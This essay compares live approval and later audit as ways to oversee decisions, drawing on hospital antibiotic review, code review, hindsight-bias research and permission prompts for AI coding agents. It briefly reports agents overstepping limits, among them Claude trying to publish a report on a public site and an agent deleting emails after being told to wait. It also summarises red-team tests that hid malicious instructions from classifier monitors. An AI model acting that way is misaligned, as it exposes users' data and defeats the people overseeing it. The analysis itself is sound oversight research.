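Hospitals have come closer than the experiments with AI agents to comparing how well people judge the same kind of decision early and late. Many have a pharmacist or infection specialist check orders for strong antibiotics, because unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread. The check can happen before treatment starts or a few days later. Some software projects review code both before and after adding it to the shared version. Later reviewers can have information that nobody had earlier, but they may also know the outcome, which can make them judge the original decision more harshly or more kindly than it deserves.

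### Antibiotic orders on the first day and the third

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, compared two kinds of pharmacist check on antibiotic orders at four hospitals in North Carolina. They had planned for pharmacists to approve certain strong antibiotics before the first dose, but the hospitals considered this unworkable, mainly because their leaders believed doctors did not want restrictions on prescribing. In the early check the hospitals accepted, a patient could receive the first dose before the pharmacist reviewed the order, so it was not live approval. In the later check, the pharmacist reviewed the order after about 72 hours. Each hospital used one check for six months and then the other, and the pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 2,692 patients in all.

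| | Early review | Review at about 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Culture results available | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Antibiotic judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Pharmacist advised stopping or a narrower drug | 13.0% | 29.1% |
| Pharmacist advised a different dose | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| Doctor followed all of the advice, where given | 64.1% | 53.5% |

A culture, a laboratory test that identifies bacteria by growing them from a patient's sample, usually takes at least a day. Later reviewers had the results almost twice as often and judged twice as many antibiotics inappropriate.

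Pharmacists judged 11% of vancomycin orders inappropriate in early review and 37% in later review, but many of the additional orders they faulted may have been reasonable when the doctor wrote them. By the later review, the question was whether to continue the drug rather than whether to start it. A doctor who suspects a resistant infection may be right to start vancomycin on Monday but wrong to continue it on Thursday, after a culture shows that the infection isn't resistant.

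The patients also differed between the two kinds of review. The median hospital stay was two or three days, so many patients had gone home before a 72-hour review, and doctors had presumably stopped the drug for some of the others. Nobody checked the pharmacists' verdicts, so the study gives no catch rate or false alarm rate for either.

Finding more problems did not lead to many more changes in treatment. Doctors followed all of the advice after 284 of 1,456 early reviews and 249 of 1,236 later ones, about 20% in both cases. They may have been reluctant to change a treatment that seemed to be working. But later advice more often meant stopping a drug or switching to a narrower one, which is a bigger step than adjusting a dose.

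Antibiotic use fell by 40 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days during later review, compared with the same months a year earlier (95% confidence interval 9 to 72). During early review it rose by 4, but the interval runs from a fall of 56 to a rise of 65, so the study was too small to tell whether early review reduced use just as much.

Some doctors also avoided the reviewers. In surveys, 11 of 43 doctors said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once during the early-review period to avoid dealing with the pharmacist, and 14 of 37 said the same of the later-review period. These groups are too small to show which kind of review doctors avoided more, but waiting until after the first dose to review prescriptions clearly did not end the avoidance.

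### Approval prevents bad starts, and later review ends treatments that have run too long

A 2017 crossover trial by Tamma and colleagues used a better measure of whether treatment was right, because at least two infection specialists judged it against the hospital's guidelines. Four medical teams at a large teaching hospital spent four months with one kind of check and four with the other. This time, the approval came before the prescription took effect. About 1,500 patients received antibiotics.

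| Treatment that did not follow the guidelines | Approval beforehand | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 41% | 36% |

Approval produced much better treatment on the first day, but later review produced slightly better treatment on the third. Treatment under approval got worse between the two days, probably because a drug chosen on the first day no longer suited the evidence by the third, and nobody had to reconsider it. Antibiotic use fell under later review and stayed about level under approval.

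The choice between approval on the first day and review on the third therefore depends on when the harm occurs. Review on the third day is too late for a very sick patient who gets the wrong drug in the first hours, but approval on the first day does little to prevent thousands of patients from taking strong antibiotics for a week longer than they need to.

The main counter-evidence comes from a hospital that stopped requiring prior approval for three common antibiotics and instead reviewed prescriptions later. In *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014) followed 55,336 patients at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital over the two years before and the two years after the switch. They report that antibiotic use increased significantly afterward.

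The figures are easy to misread because they describe changes in a trend. In the approval years, total use was falling by 9.75 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days every month. After the switch, the trend changed by +9.65, so total use was almost flat, falling by 0.10 a month, rather than rising. The earlier decline could not have continued indefinitely, since two years at that rate removes 234 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days.

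Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, also points out that the trend in antifungal use turned upward even though the hospital still required approval for those drugs. Something other than the switch may therefore have affected prescribing. However, use of a group of strong antibiotics that still needed approval did not change significantly, as one would expect if the switch was responsible. I think this study is a reason to doubt that later review can simply replace approval, but not proof that it can't.

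Later review can also come at a moment when it achieves little. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* reports a randomized trial covering 21,842 admissions at ten hospitals, in which specialists reviewed the antibiotics patients were about to take home. Overall prescribing at discharge did not fall, although prescribing improved for selected patients with uncomplicated infections.

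Many hospitals use both approval and later review. In *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, a US survey, 3 programs said they relied mainly on approval, 32 on later review and 25 on a mixture. Of the 32, 86% still required approval for carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors try to save for resistant infections.

### Code reviewed before and after it goes in

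Software projects make a similar choice when they decide whether to review a change before or after a developer adds it to the shared code. Agents' pull requests now go through staged review, which happens before the change is added. Reviewing afterward is closer to an audit, although colleagues can still remove the change.

In the late 1990s, Apache, the project behind a widely used web server, began letting trusted developers commit code before it was reviewed. *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a presentation slide on the change, lists reasons including developers' fragmented time and the mismatch between when reviews happened and when people worked. When review came first, developers had to wait for colleagues who were busy or asleep.

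Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, compared code review before and after a commit in Apache and three other projects that used both. They adjusted for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of the people involved. Reviews after the commit were quicker in all four projects, but reviewers discussed fewer issues. At Apache, these reviews took 37% less time and reviewers raised 26% fewer issues.

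This could mean that people review less thoroughly after code is committed, but there are other explanations. Only trusted developers could commit before review, and their changes probably had fewer faults, a difference that adjusting for years of experience may not fully capture. Reviewers may also not bother to suggest small improvements to code that already works. An "issue" here is any comment that a reviewer inserted into the quoted code, including questions and misunderstandings.

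Only 8% of Apache's commits received any reply. Developers on these projects comment only when they have something to add, so silence could mean that several people read and approved of the change, or that nobody read it. One Apache developer feared that the policy would become "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found some evidence against this, because the monthly number of reviews rose and fell closely with the number of commits (a correlation of 0.80). The number of reviews done before a commit followed the number of commits less closely. People can leave a waiting change unread because it can't break anything yet, whereas a faulty commit affects everyone who works on the code.

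When reviewers objected to a commit, they usually did so quickly. The median time to the first reply was between two and four hours, depending on the project, and only 2% to 3% of issues were raised after more than a week. That is a short time for a fault to sit in code that only developers are using, though it would be a long time if every commit reached customers at once.

Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, simulated software teams to find out whether reviewing code before or after it is committed works better. The answer depended on the team's circumstances, and in many cases the difference was too small to matter in practice. In a comment on the Stack Exchange question *Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, a "Tobias B.", apparently Baum, wrote that the researchers had no measurements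 from real projects for many of the model's inputs.

### Judging a decision by its result

The hospital pharmacists had to decide what a patient should take from now on, so any new information was useful. They could leave aside the question of blame, but an auditor investigating why a developer approved a harmful command often has to decide whether the developer should have known better, and knowing the result can mislead the auditor.

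In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely. Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34% and a Gurkha victory 21%. Those told that the British had won gave a British victory 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%. The account was otherwise the same, and Fischhoff had assigned the "true" endings, so the higher estimates could not all reflect a better understanding of the war.

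In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who really didn't know it did. Hindsight bias is therefore hard to notice in oneself. An auditor who reads that a command erased a database will probably believe, sincerely, that the danger was visible in the prompt and that they would have seen it.

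In 1988, Baron and Hershey described a related error, now called outcome bias, in which people rate a decision as worse because it ended badly. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. An operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the patient had died. The students knew they had all the relevant information the doctor had, and most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

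Experts make the same error when judging work in their own field. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or the reverse. They asked 112 anesthesiologists to review the cases, showing each reviewer only one version of each. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

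An outcome can sometimes be useful evidence about the decision that led to it. Suppose that half of a company's developers check commands carefully and 1% of their approvals cause damage, while the other half don't check and 10% of theirs do. If an auditor knows only that one approval caused damage, the chance that a careless developer gave it is 10 in 11, or 91%. Similarly, the anesthesiologists could have reasoned that a permanent injury suggested errors missing from the record. Baron and Hershey's students couldn't justify their judgments this way, because nothing about the doctor's decision was hidden from them. The outcome should add less to an auditor's judgment when the auditor can see more of the decision directly.

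Outcomes also determine which decisions get audited. Suppose agents delete 1,000 folders with developers' approval. Twenty of the approvals are careless, and each has a 5% chance of leading to the loss of something important. The other 980 are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance. On average, about one careless approval and one careful approval will end in a loss. If the company investigates only losses, it will study those two decisions, probably blame both developers, and never look at the 19 careless approvals that did no harm.

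### Slow motion and intent

Later reviewers can also go through an event more slowly than it happened, which may affect how they judge the intent of the people involved. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, showed 1,610 people either surveillance footage of a fatal shooting or video of a hard tackle in American football. Those who watched in slow motion thought the act was more intentional, partly because the person seemed to have had more time. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*, viewers of the shooting rated the gunman's time to assess the situation at 55 out of 100 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion.

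Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports the best-known figure from this research. In simulations based on viewers' answers, 39 of 1,000 juries would have begun their discussion unanimous for conviction after the normal video, compared with 150 after the slow one. Much of that difference arises because all twelve jurors must agree. If jurors decide independently, the figures correspond to about 76% and 85% of individual jurors favoring conviction, a difference of nine percentage points that is still serious in a murder trial.

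Professional referees may be less easily swayed, and two studies of soccer referees disagree about this. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, had 88 elite referees judge 60 tackles from international matches, half at normal speed and half at a quarter of it. Two former international referees had already agreed on the right decision for each. The referees matched it 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference that could be chance. But they gave harsher punishments in slow motion. The published statistical model implies these figures for a typical referee and tackle:

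| Correct decision | Red card given at normal speed | Red card given in slow motion |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | 41% | 63% |

Slow motion made the referees more willing to send a player off, but not much better at recognizing who deserved it. If a deserved red card counts as a catch and an undeserved one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d') is about 1.4 at normal speed and 1.5 in slow motion, while the criterion (c) drops from about 0.9 to 0.4.

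Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found that slow motion did not make 80 elite English officials more likely to judge incidents deliberate. The officials called 54% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed. In slow motion they judged yellow-card fouls less severely and red-card fouls more severely, so it seems to have helped them tell the two apart.

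The designs differ enough to explain some of the conflict. Spitz and colleagues showed exactly the same action in the slow-motion and normal-speed versions of a tackle. Mather and Breivik kept every clip to six seconds, so the normal-speed version included more of the build-up and aftermath. Their officials also saw each incident twice before answering, and their answers were compared with the on-field referee's decision rather than a later panel's. Slow motion probably makes ordinary viewers see more intent, but it is still unclear whether it biases experts who watch an incident more than once.

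### Why a video referee needs a threshold

Soccer nevertheless relies on replay. A video assistant referee checks incidents that could decide a match, such as goals, penalties and red cards, and can advise the referee to look again. In a 2021 study of 2,195 matches, Spitz, Wagemans and others found that the system raised the accuracy of the decisions it covered from about 92% to 98%. The people who decided which calls were correct presumably used video too, so the study may overstate the improvement. Replay still settles many questions that no referee could answer reliably at full speed, such as whether a foul took place inside the penalty area.

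Yet the video referee is supposed to replace a decision only if it was a "clear and obvious error", not merely because they would have made a different one. This rule protects the flow of the match. It also makes mathematical sense, because when the first decision is usually right, a reviewer who corrects every apparent mistake can do more harm than good.

Suppose referees make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and get 920 right. A very good reviewer, with a d' of about 2.6, can overturn either every decision they disagree with or only those that look clearly wrong.

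| | Overturn whenever in disagreement | Overturn only clear errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong decisions overturned | 90% | 60% |
| Share of right decisions overturned | 10% | 1% |
| Mistakes corrected, of 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Right decisions spoiled, of 920 | 92 | 9 |
| Right decisions after review | 900 | 959 |

The eager reviewer lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%, while the cautious one, with the same eyesight and video, raises it to 96%. When mistakes are rare, a reviewer needs strong evidence to conclude that one occurred, for the same reason as at permission prompts.

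Under the soccer protocol that Mather and Breivik quote, referees should generally use slow-motion replay for facts, such as the point of contact or whether the ball was out of play, and normal speed to judge how forceful an offense was. Spitz and colleagues cite earlier experiments that support using slow motion for facts, in which slower video improved decisions about offside and about whether a foul had occurred. A similar division would make sense for reviewing an agent's session. Reading a log line by line is a good way to find out which file the agent deleted, but it may give a false idea of how much time the person watching had to stop it. No experiment has yet tested whether logs have this effect.

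### Reducing the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome does not work well. Fischhoff's participants failed to do so when he asked them, and so did mock jurors in a 1995 study by Kamin and Rachlinski. Some of the jurors decided whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others read parallel evidence after a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Warning this second group about hindsight made no significant difference.

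Making people think of other ways events could have gone helps more. In 1988, Arkes and others gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then estimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason for each diagnosis, although the difference was barely statistically significant. Asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias. In 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that when people had to list ten alternative outcomes, which is difficult, the real one seemed even more inevitable to them.

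Correcting a misleading presentation removes part of its effect. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, Converse and colleagues found that viewers who saw the video at both normal and slow speed read less intent into the act than those who saw only the slow version, but more than those who saw only the normal one. Telling viewers how many seconds had really passed also reduced the difference but did not remove it. The officials in Mather and Breivik's study gave similar verdicts on intent and punishment whichever speed they saw first, so the order may not matter for experts.

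Hiding the outcome is the only remedy that can remove its influence completely, because reviewers can't react to something they don't know. The gap of about 30 points between the two versions of Caplan and colleagues' cases could not have arisen if the anesthesiologists had read them without the last line, which gave the outcome. But outcomes are hard to conceal. Reviewers who receive only cases that went wrong will guess that this one did too, so an auditor would have to mix in similar cases that ended well. Some of what the outcome reveals is also useful, as the pharmacists' culture results were. A reviewer can use that information without letting it affect the verdict by recording a judgment of the decision before learning what happened, and then deciding what to repair.

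The first of these judgments needs a record of what the person could see at the time, and people can disagree about what that includes. The Citigroup trader, for example, could see only 18 of the 711 warnings without scrolling. Someone who reads all 711 in an investigator's report is judging a different decision from the one the trader faced. Showing reviewers only the first 18 would test whether the trader missed something in plain view, while showing them the full list, with the same need to scroll, would test whether a reasonable person would have looked further.

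A company could also show the original screen to several people who know nothing about the case and count how many approve the action. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command during routine work. An auditor who knew that one such command had wiped a server would probably call the person who approved it careless, and might never learn that most of their colleagues would have approved it too.

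## Which decisions need to be made live

The choice between live approval and a later audit depends on how well people judge actions at each point, how much harm they can still undo after an audit, and how much time and money each check takes.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose an action has a probability p of being bad, and a bad action does harm H, measured in dollars. (Earlier formulas used H for the catch rate.) If nobody checks, the expected harm is pH. A live reviewer stops a share q_L of bad actions before they do any harm, so live approval prevents pH × q_L on average. An auditor catches a share q_A but can undo only a share u of the harm, so an audit prevents pH × q_A × u. If the two checks cost c_L and c_A, live approval is the better choice when

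pH × (q_L − q_A × u) > c_L − c_A

The left side is the extra harm that live approval prevents, and the right side is its extra cost.

In the examples below, q_L is 0.136, the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, and q_A is an assumed 0.6, slightly better than people have done when judging finished work. The other figures are invented, so the results illustrate the rule and are not estimates for any real company.

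A developer can usually undo an edit to a file by restoring the old version, so u might be 0.95 for file edits. An audit then prevents 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, of the expected harm, while live approval prevents 13.6%. If one edit in 100 is bad and a bad one does $100 of harm, the audit prevents 57 cents of harm per edit and live approval prevents about 14 cents. Live approval is better only if it costs at least 43 cents less per edit than the audit, which is about 26 seconds of work for someone whose time costs $60 an hour.

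A payment is different because the money is hard to recover. Suppose u is 0.05, one payment in 1,000 is bad, and a bad one loses $100,000. The expected harm is then $100 per payment. Live approval prevents 13.6% of that harm and an audit prevents 3% (0.6 × 0.05), so the live check is worth $10.60 more, enough to pay for more than ten extra minutes of the same person's time. Someone who spent those minutes phoning the recipient would probably catch far more than 13.6% of bad payments.

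If costs are equal, live approval prevents more harm whenever u is below q_L / q_A, which is about 0.23 here. That cut-off depends heavily on the catch rates. Yan's participants caught 59.6% of overreach live, which would raise the cut-off to 0.99 and make live approval slightly better even for the file edit. A company that doesn't know its own reviewers' catch rates can't apply the rule with much confidence.

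A company can also use both live approval and audits. If it already audits an action, adding live approval prevents a further pH × q_L × (1 − q_A × u) in harm, assuming the auditor is as likely to catch a bad action the live reviewer missed as any other. This is about $13 for the payment and 6 cents for the file edit, and 6 cents pays for less than four seconds of the reviewer's time.

### What refusals and extra prompts cost

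Live reviewers also refuse some acceptable actions. If they refuse a share F of them and each wrong refusal costs D, the average cost is (1 − p) × F × D. With a false alarm rate of 3% and a cost of $20 per delayed payment, this reduces the $10.60 by 60 cents. If a wrong refusal cost more than about $350, perhaps because a supplier stopped deliveries, the live check would be worth less than the audit even if the reviewer worked for free.

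Each prompt may also make people worse at answering the others. Turan describes prompts as drawing on a single limited pool of attention. Suppose 50 prompts about file edits come before the prompt about the payment and lower the reviewer's catch rate from 17% to 5%, the early and late rates in Anthropic's test. The payment check then prevents $5 of expected harm instead of $17. The 50 edit prompts, at an average catch rate of 11%, prevent about $5.50. The total harm prevented falls from $17 to $10.50, before counting anyone's time. Auditing the edits instead would prevent $28.50 without lowering the catch rate for the payment.

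The real decline in the catch rate may be smaller, and if it is less than about seven percentage points, the edit prompts would do more good than harm.

Common rules for when an agent should consult a person omit these effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person whenever the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. The rule doesn't account for how well the person judges or how many prompts they have already answered. It lists sending an email as irreversible, so an agent that sends 300 routine emails a day would ask 300 times a day.

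### When software should ask

The problem of when to ask the user predates AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment, and it chose the option with the highest expected benefit to the user at that probability. The best option changed at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted without asking above the upper one.

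The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when someone is concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability that the person wants the window before opening it.

Horvitz's approach suits a question like "Do you want to schedule this?", which the user can answer reliably. Permission prompts often concern actions the user can't easily judge, which changes when asking is worthwhile. Suppose a wanted action has a value of 1, an unwanted one has a value of -9, asking has a value of -0.1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If users always answer correctly, the software should ask whenever the chance that they want the action is between 10% and 99%. If they approve every wanted action but stop only 13.6% of unwanted ones, asking is almost the same as acting without asking, so the software should ask only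 when that chance is between about 90% and 92%. It should do nothing below that range and act without asking above it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) is a more recent model in which an AI chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Being asked burdens the person whichever they choose, just as a developer loses a few seconds to a prompt even when they approve it without reading it.

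### Sorting actions by reversibility

The share u is hard to estimate for each action, so designers usually sort actions into a few classes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four:

| Class | Possible repair | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None needed, because the action changes nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
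| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Correcting an email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | None, or only at a prohibitive cost | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of data |

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model or a better plan can't remove the consequences of a step the agent has already taken. People can reduce those consequences only by changing the tools, such as adding a way to cancel, or by putting irreversible steps later in the task.

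Late correction can waste little work when steps are reversible. Zhai and colleagues tested agents on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps in which the user changed their mind partway through. Agents that went back only to the earliest step that conflicted with the new request did about as well as agents that started over, and they discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But every simulated tool had a label giving its class, while a real auditor may have to work out what an action affected before undoing it.

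An action's type alone doesn't determine its class. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Even fetching a web page, which Zhai and colleagues class as changing nothing, can leak a password if the agent puts the password in the page's address.

The class can also change over time. A deleted file is recoverable only while a backup exists, and a wrong price in a database is easy to correct until customers start placing orders. So u should be the share of harm that people can still undo by the time the auditor is likely to look. An action might have a u of 0.95 if someone audits it within an hour and 0.3 if they wait two weeks.

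### The case for judging results

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should often let an agent act and then judge the result. Their main reason is that people find code hard to understand, so seeing what an action did is often easier than predicting what it will do. Because this is risky, they propose a way to undo actions and limits on the damage from actions that nobody can undo. They built both into GoEx, a program that carries out an agent's actions.

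GoEx can keep successive versions of files, so a user can return to an earlier one. For online services, it pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it. A developer or a language model can write these pairs. GoEx records whether each undo worked, and Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action. That is acceptable for a stray chat message, but not if the first failure involves the company's accounts.

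For databases, GoEx can generate a reverse operation and test it on a small mock copy, or it can leave the change uncommitted until the user accepts or cancels it. Leaving the change uncommitted offers the stronger guarantee, but other users may have to wait for the decision. It is also a staged review rather than an audit, because the change hasn't fully taken effect. Part of the case for judging results therefore supports delaying changes until someone has reviewed them.

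To limit damage, GoEx gives the agent access only to services that the user's request mentions. A request to send a Slack message gives it access to Slack but not to the user's bank. This limit is coarse, since an agent with access to Slack could still send a confidential file to the wrong person.

*GoEx* presents a design and does not test human judgment. In the later experiments, people who reviewed finished work still missed about half of the errors. Patil and colleagues also acknowledge that checking the result is not always best. They suggest judging a cake by tasting it rather than reading the recipe, but judging an audit report by checking the process behind it. The process matters there because a wrong total can look as plausible as the right one.

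Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that people need to oversee agents in real time, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors. The evidence on reviewing finished work supports that premise, but it doesn't follow that oversight must be live. Live reviewers miss errors too, and an auditor can examine the record of the agent's steps as well as its output. The argument is strongest for harm that nobody can repair. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step.

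### Messages, leaks and small harms that add up

Many emails don't need live approval because they don't have to go out immediately. An email program may allow only a short time to recall a sent message, but if the agent saves emails as drafts, a person can review them together at the end of the hour and prevent all the harm from the mistakes they catch. The table assumes that this staged review has the same 60% catch rate as an audit.

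| Action | u | Live approval prevents | Audit prevents | Staged review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | 0.95 | 13.6% | 57% | 60% |
| Email | 0.3 | 13.6% | 18% | 60% |
| Payment | 0.05 | 13.6% | 3% | 60% |

Staged review is the best option in every row if the delay doesn't matter. A file edit usually isn't worth delaying, because an audit prevents almost as much harm and lets the agent continue. Delaying emails and payments may be well worth it. An irreversible action needs a decision before it takes effect, but that decision only has to be made live, while the agent waits, if the action is urgent or the agent's next steps depend on it.

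Data leaks are harder to repair. If an agent publishes a password, the company can change it, but this helps only if nobody has used it yet. The company can't make people forget customers' medical records once they have read them. The auditor may also never find out who copied the data, so both q_A and u can be low.

A leak therefore has to be stopped before the data leaves, but that doesn't require asking a person to approve every message. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's classifier blocked this because it checks where data is going as well as what the command does. A check on the destination wouldn't stop a leak to an approved recipient, such as the outside auditor in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who was supposed to receive totals but not raw invoices.

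The rule can also fail when an agent takes many small actions. Suppose an agent emails a price to 1,000 customers, there is a 1% chance that the price is wrong, and each wrong email costs $5. Judged separately, the expected harm from each email is five cents, and live approval would prevent less than one cent of it. But the emails share a template, so if one is wrong they all are, and the loss is $5,000. Checking the template once prevents $6.80 of expected harm, as much as checking all 1,000 emails separately with the same catch rate. The agent could also send ten emails and wait for a review before sending the rest, which would limit the loss to $50 if the reviewer noticed the mistake.

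A running total can show when small harms with different causes have together become serious. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as authorizing the release of a weapon). When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to stop and get new authorization. If an office agent's emails each scored 0.01 and the limit were 0.5, the agent would stop after 50 emails. The score measures only how permanent an action is, so 50 harmless emails would use as much of the budget as 50 damaging ones. A limit on money spent or records changed, like the hard limits in trading, would track harm more closely.

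### Three ways to use human attention

Many designers want people to approve only high-impact actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), for example, recommends letting routine work proceed within declared limits and pausing for human review when an action is high-stakes or irreversible. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a similar approach at Dayos, a business software company. For its internal IT support, Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

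| Share of requests | Examples | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Changes to live systems or security | People do the work without the agent |

This uses engineers' time sensibly, but its success depends on accurate sorting. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible because staff can withdraw access later. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to salary records, that person could copy them long before the next audit. There is also little evidence that people judge better when they see only the important prompts, and Yan's experiment found no such benefit.

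People can also approve plans and limits before the agent starts, so that one decision covers many actions. If a developer spends five minutes on a plan that leads to 200 actions, the review takes 1.5 seconds per action, and the agent isn't running while the developer thinks. Claude Code's users often reject plans, so many users clearly read them. But an agent can still carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and limits protect people only if people choose them well. Yan's participants with standing rules let through more overreach than those who judged every action. The software must also enforce the limits, because instructions alone can fail. Yue's agent deleted her emails after she had told it to wait.

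The remaining option is to let an automatic reviewer decide live and have people audit the results. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. If it did as well with payments, it would prevent $86 more expected harm per payment than an audit would, while a person who caught 13.6% would prevent $10.60 more. But the audit matters more under this arrangement, because without it people may never see the actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

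### How Claude Code and Cursor decide

Claude Code's auto mode sends tool calls to a classifier that checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Bad actions are probably more common after repeated blocks, which makes each live check more valuable.

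The classifier blocks some actions outright instead of prompting the user to decide. According to Anthropic, it never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This hard limit is sensible because the harm is permanent and people approve too many dangerous prompts.

Two outside tests give some idea of how well the classifier resists deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded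 against Anthropic's latest models, so this test is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agent, made a similar system the default for new users in 2026. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the system's classifier is more lenient when the stakes are low. It can also open files before deciding. The command `python script.py` shows almost nothing about what the script does, but the classifier can read the script, which a hurried person might not do.

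Cursor's classifier reviews only actions that existing permissions and isolation don't already cover, and it blocks about 4% of those. It sends its reason to the agent instead of prompting the user, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. The system therefore rarely interrupts people, but these figures, like an approval rate, don't measure how well it judges actions. Gomes and McPeak describe a test set with 6,122 labeled examples from real use, plus invented dangerous cases, but don't report the classifier's catch rate or false alarm rate on it.

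Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People did much worse than the classifier in a test, but a person can add to the classifier's decision instead of replacing it. In that test, requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only another 0.6% of the dangerous commands. For a payment with $100 of expected harm, this would prevent about 57 cents of harm. For a change that has one chance in 1,000 of doing $10 million of damage, it would prevent $57. A careful engineer who caught 60% of what the classifier missed would prevent about $660 of expected harm from the same change. The advice therefore makes sense when the stakes are very high and the person really studies the change instead of clicking through a second prompt.

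### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. Its main rule on human oversight, *Article 14*, covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so it usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding agent. People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use, which includes monitoring them, overriding or reversing their output, and stopping them safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so they could include live approval, live monitoring and later review.

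The article requires approval before action in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong match can lead to an arrest, which a later audit can't fully undo, so confirming it beforehand fits the rule above. But the exceptions include some of the settings where a mistake could do the most harm.

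None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

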